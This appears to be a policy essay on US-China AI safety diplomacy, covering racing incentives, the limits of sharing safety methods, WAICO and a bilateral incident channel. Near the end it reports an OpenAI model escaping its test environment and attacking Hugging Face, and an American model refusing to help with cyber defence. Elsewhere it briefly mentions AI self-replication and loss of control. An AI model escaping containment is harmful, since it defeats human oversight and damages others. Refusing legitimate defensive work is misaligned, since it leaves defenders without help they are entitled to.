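| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
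|---|---|---|
| The state slows down | 12 | −4 |
| The state races | 16 | 0 |

If both states slow down, each gets 6 from its own caution and 6 from the other's, and neither loses the lead. A state that slows down alone gets 6 and loses 10. A state that races while the other slows down gets 6 from the other's caution and 10 from the lead. Whatever its rival does, a state does better by 4 if it races, so both race and get 0 instead of 12. The two states can therefore agree completely about the danger, share every safety method they have, and still race.

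The result depends on the numbers. If the loss from a takeover were 200 instead of 100, slowing down would be worth 12 to the state that did it, more than the 10 the lead is worth, and each state would slow down whatever the other did. Russell is, in effect, trying to reduce the value of the lead. If he could convince both governments that it was worth less than 6, they would not need a treaty either. Bengio's rules would instead take away the 16, because a state that expects its rival to detect cheating and start racing again cannot count on keeping the lead for long.

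Hinton's example favors his case because it assumes that a safety method wouldn't change how much risk the rival takes. The rival might take more risks, as some drivers do when they get better brakes. If it sped up until its chance of an escape was back at 10%, the first state would have helped its rival and gained nothing.

### Can states share safety without sharing capability?

The case for cooperation therefore depends largely on how much a safety method helps the rival in other ways. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) gives the usual version of Hinton's view, that states may hold back what makes AI smarter but should be willing to share what makes it friendly. The Shanghai Municipal Government carried more careful wording, in which Hinton says the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent" of those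 for making it smarter. By saying "moderately", he concedes that sharing safety techniques will also leak some capability.

Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known alignment method, as their example of a safety technique that also improves performance. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make models behave as people want. It also turned programs that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which is a large part of what customers now pay for.

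The overlap is to be expected, since an AI that does what its user intends is both better aligned and more useful. A method that makes an AI trustworthy can also help a military less directly, by letting a general deploy a system he would otherwise keep away from anything important. Hinton might reply that he wants AI to be benevolent, which is different from obedient, and that an AI that cared about people everywhere would make a poor weapon. That is fair, but it also gives governments less reason to adopt methods for making AI benevolent.

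Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research rivals could do together at an acceptable risk. They ran no experiment. They took four areas in which cooperation was already emerging or had prominent advocates, and considered for each whether joint work might

- advance dangerous capabilities everywhere,
- help the rival more than oneself,
- expose other sensitive information, or
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

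The paper finds two areas well suited to cooperation, verification and protocols. Verification means confirming claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This adds little to anyone's capabilities, because the inspector mostly checks facts that the developer already knows. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its chips and security, and a rival that helped to design the checks might build in a way to cheat them. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols include a common definition of an AI incident and shared standards for protecting a model's files from theft. They reveal little because they record what all sides already know, though states may shape the standards to favour their own companies.

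The authors consider it riskier to share infrastructure and evaluation methods. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models. Techniques that evaluators use to find the limits of a model's abilities can also improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also helps anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. The authors do not rule out joint work in these areas, and think it could begin with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

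The paper has 22 authors, and several have a stake in the answer, including Bengio, Trager, Mindermann and two people from the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. They are still open about the risks, and they say they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation or settle which area is best.

The four areas do not include methods for training an AI to be benevolent, which Hinton most wants states to share. The paper allows that a state could share a technique that reliably stopped AI from copying or improving itself without permission, if doing so lowered the risk to the world and gave away no secrets. Whether any such technique would meet those conditions is disputed.

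Their findings are more encouraging for Bengio's kind of agreement. Verification is one of the safest subjects for rivals to work on together, and two states would need it to slow AI development without having to trust each other. The tools are not ready. When the paper appeared in April 2025, methods for checking how much computing power a developer uses were at an early stage, and they would have to withstand tampering by the state being inspected.

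## What critics say, and what the dialogue has changed

The sceptics' main charge is that Beijing gains more from these talks than it gives. One can believe this and still accept everything Hinton, Bengio and Russell say about AI. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, went to WAIC in July 2026. He favours engagement but sets out the sceptics' case in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

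Graylin's Chinese contacts asked above all for the United States to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. A sceptic would say this gives China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Chinese regulators also use "safety" largely to mean control of information, so a joint safety agenda could make content rules that the United States opposes look more legitimate. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China founded in July 2026, could spread Chinese technical standards under a multilateral label.

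Safety can also be used to argue for giving China more chips. Several Chinese developers told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it cut corners. In his WAIC speech that month, President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control and, in the same paragraph, asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", according to the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026). He most likely had American export controls in mind. Western scientists who vouch for China as a partner in safety may make those controls harder to defend, even if they don't mean to.

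The scientists can fairly reply to part of this that relaxing export controls is not among the main requests in their joint statements, and that a government can discuss AI accidents with a rival while refusing to sell it chips. More generally, Graylin thinks the sceptics are "right about motive but wrong about consequence", because an arrangement that requires no sacrifice from Beijing can still leave both countries better off and give each a new way to check on the other. He cites as a precedent the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to keep encounters between their navies from escalating, even though both expected to remain enemies.

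That works well for modest arrangements, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, but less well for limits on what each side may build, where either side could gain by cheating and the tools for detecting it are not ready. Distrust is also mutual. The Chinese experts Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word.

### Does Beijing mean the same thing by safety?

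The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society report, explains that in discussions of AI it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to the risk of people losing control of AI. Two delegations can therefore sign the same statement supporting AI safety but have different understandings of what they have promised.

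Graylin thinks the difference is still large. People close to China's regulators told him that safety in practice means keeping AI-generated text within state rules and away from sensitive politics. The leading laboratories treat it as a matter of compliance, and already find the existing rules a burden. They pay little attention to loss of control, though some of China's safety institutes have begun to. He concludes that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far in Beijing, and that proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks have better prospects. (The London declaration had moved in that direction three months earlier.)

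His sources are unnamed, so nobody can check what they told him. But Chinese insiders had little reason to play down their own country's interest in safety to an American visitor, which makes the account more believable. If it is right, it particularly weakens Hinton's argument that states will share safety methods because they all fear a takeover.

The best evidence on the other side is Xi's speech to WAIC, in which he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

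Arcesati was still unsure what Xi meant by "control", which in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal had published an essay that seemed to her to use the term more broadly, to mean preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. She saw one hint of a more technical worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since a flaw in how a model is built would be inherent. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and also contributed to the Asia Society report, is more confident. She thinks the distinction overlaps with the Western one between misalignment and misuse.

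Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the same forum that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it in passing. She suggests this is because Chinese models have nearly caught up, and a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere. Sincerity may not matter much at first, because a government that adopts safety rules to look responsible still has safety rules, but it would matter once the rules became expensive to follow.

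Xi also called for laws and regulations on AI risk but didn't name any. Officials can learn from such a speech what they are allowed to say about a subject, but it doesn't require companies to do anything.

Chinese institutions have made more specific promises since 2025, though most of them are voluntary. Concordia AI describes several that came out around WAIC that July:

- An updated set of company commitments, which 22 firms had signed. They promise safety teams and testing, and now also to prevent risks "in frontier fields". The update doesn't define those risks, and it dropped the original's references to agents and robots. The published examples of what companies do to comply are fairly generic.
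- A Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposes risk assessments, emergency response, sharing of information about threats, and safety tests that countries would recognise from one another. The conference issued it rather than the central government, and nobody has been publicly charged with carrying it out.
- The risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI itself.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of leading institutions launched in February 2025, also held its first big public event at that conference. An official of the state planning commission confirmed there that the association had government support.

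Triolo takes all this more seriously than Graylin does, in the same publication. He says thinking in China changed greatly between the 2025 and 2026 conferences, and that a leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". He was especially impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds large models and so knows how to test them. (Triolo spoke on a WAIC panel about international cooperation, so he is not a detached observer.)

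But he also found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before its release, or that a bad test result would stop the release. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be judging its competitors. Graylin and Triolo therefore agree more than they appear to. China has people who understand loss of control and can test for it, and a leader who has mentioned it in public. But the country seems to lack anyone with both the duty and the power to hold back a dangerous model.

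Open-weight models will probably be the first test of whether China will give up a significant advantage for the sake of safety. Xi put openness first among his four principles and safety second, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects free Chinese models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A government worried about losing control of AI would sometimes have to forgo that advantage by withholding a model. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, but as Arcesati notes, it might only want to stop know-how from leaking. Limits that also applied to users inside China would be better evidence of concern about safety.

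### Does attendance lend prestige to China's bid to lead?

Lea Thome reads the whole conference as an instrument of Chinese policy. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, she traces how it grew from serving Shanghai's industrial plans to serving "Beijing's bid for global AI leadership". She lists Hinton among its notable speakers over those years, along with Elon Musk and Henry Kissinger.

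The organisers value such guests. In its publicity for the 2025 opening, the Shanghai Municipal Government put "international award winners" in the headline and counted 12 of them in the audience. In the critics' view, these guests were helping to advertise WAICO, the body that Premier Li Qiang proposed at the opening.

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened. According to Graylin, the reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, but no major Western democracy. WAICO is based in Shanghai and focuses on helping poorer countries use AI. Xi's promises at the conference had the same purpose. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, set up cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and give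 30 countries access to a weather-warning system.

Observers disagree about whether WAICO is a rival to the United Nations, which had held its own first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva less than two weeks earlier. Some think China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others point out that WAICO's programme closely resembles a fund for AI skills and computing power that the UN Secretary-General has proposed, so the two could be combined. Graylin believes the first group is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do, so he recommends that Western countries take part as observers. Schaefer sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, but won't believe it is gaining traction until it has a broader range of members.

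Western scientists play little part in either account. A government in Jakarta or Belgrade has other reasons to join WAICO, such as cheap models and free training. The 2026 conference is a rough test of how much the scientists matter. Thome notes a decline in American representation, and none of the prominent Western technologists and former officials she lists from earlier years came. Hinton and Russell don't appear to have taken part, and Bengio only sent a video. China founded WAICO anyway, with the UN Secretary-General giving an opening address, and Fortune ran the Associated Press report by Ng and Chan (2026) under a headline that flattered Xi, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. Famous guests may have helped a little in 2025, when the idea was new, but it is hard to believe that they decided anything.

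State media can also borrow a visitor's prestige by quoting him in support of something he didn't quite say. In August 2025 the English site of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (2025), He Yin's People's Daily commentary on the conference. He Yin wrote that, as Bengio had observed, "AI products should be treated as global public goods". The Venice statement, which Bengio signed in 2024, describes AI *safety*, rather than AI products, as a global public good. The difference is considerable, because the owner of a product can sell it to some countries and refuse it to others. He Yin then praised open access to AI and China's gift of a weather-warning system to Djibouti and Mongolia.

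Bengio's other remarks make it hard to call this a distortion, though it looks like one. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises a talk in which he said that advanced AI itself "must be managed as a global public good". Bengio made the same argument that December in an essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), so he applies the phrase to the technology as well as to its safety. No transcript of his WAIC remarks has turned up, and he may have said exactly what He reported.

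The fairer complaint is that He left out why Bengio wants countries to manage AI together. In the essay, Bengio's reason is that AI could let weak actors cause chaos, concentrate power among strong ones, or escape control. The commentary instead presents him as supporting wider distribution of products. That is close to the position of the Premier, who had told the same conference that AI should be an international public good. Concordia AI singled out Bengio's keynote for its attention to safety, but an English-speaking reader of Qiushi would not have guessed that.

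### Has the dialogue changed policy?

The contacts are well documented. Hinton met officials in July 2025, for example, and state-linked Chinese figures signed that month's Shanghai Consensus. The IDAIS organisers also report that Chinese officials were enthusiastic, but this is weaker evidence because the organisers have an interest in saying so and hosts are usually polite about the work of eminent guests. This evidence shows that the scientists' ideas could reach people in government, but it is much harder to establish whether those people acted on them.

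The case that the dialogue influenced Chinese policy rests mostly on timing. Xi spoke of loss of control at WAIC a year after Hinton did. But Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist, had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, three months before Hinton arrived. Concordia AI reports that at WAIC that July, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". If he told the Politburo the same thing in April, it heard the argument from a Chinese expert first, though the earlier IDAIS rounds may have influenced him. Lu's explanation, that China began to care when its own models became powerful, does not depend on foreign scientists' influence.

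The evidence of influence is clearer among researchers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of July 2025 uses red lines and early-warning indicators, much like the Beijing and Venice statements of the year before. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, took part in IDAIS, and the chief executive of Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, signed the Shanghai Consensus. But Zhou had already proposed red lines and "yellow" warning lines at WAIC in July 2024. That was after the Beijing statement but two months before the scientists in Venice called for early-warning thresholds, so influence may also have run from Shanghai to the West. Western AI companies were using similar thresholds by then. The phrase "red line" is weak evidence by itself, because Chinese planners had long used it for limits such as the minimum area of farmland.

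Much of the detail about 2025 comes from Concordia AI, which took part in these events and has a stake in their success. Its factual reporting has held up well, and it is frank about vague commitments and uninformative readouts. Its view that there is a "growing consensus" among leading experts deserves more caution, because most people who accept an invitation to a dialogue on extreme risks already worry about them.

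### The official channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments now have their own agreement on AI. Xi and President Trump held their second meeting of 2026 in Washington in late September, and the White House announced the AI results in a fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that officials will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due by November. They will also set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War hotline. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

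The name of the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", suggests more than the agreement contains. Hinton and Russell use "superintelligence" to mean AI far cleverer than people, but Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during the visit that it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

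It is unclear whether the scientists brought this about. The closest link is a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, held alongside WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI organised it with the Carnegie Endowment, two institutes at Tsinghua University and two Oxford groups. It dealt with nearly the same problem 14 months before the summit, but its rules kept speakers' names secret, so nobody can trace what became of its ideas. Berkowitz mentions only officials, above all Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who concentrated on the channel at the preparatory meetings.

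That summer, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Loke, the defenders turned to a Chinese model after an American one refused to help with cyber defence. An incident like that also gives both governments a practical reason to want a hotline, whatever they think about an AI takeover.

This gives some support to Graylin's view that rivals can cooperate without sharing a philosophy, since a president who scoffs at the danger agreed to the channel. It also shows how little such an agreement may require. In September neither side had made clear which incidents would justify a call or what the caller would have to disclose. If an AI escaped inside a private laboratory, the company would have to tell its own government before that government could alert the other.
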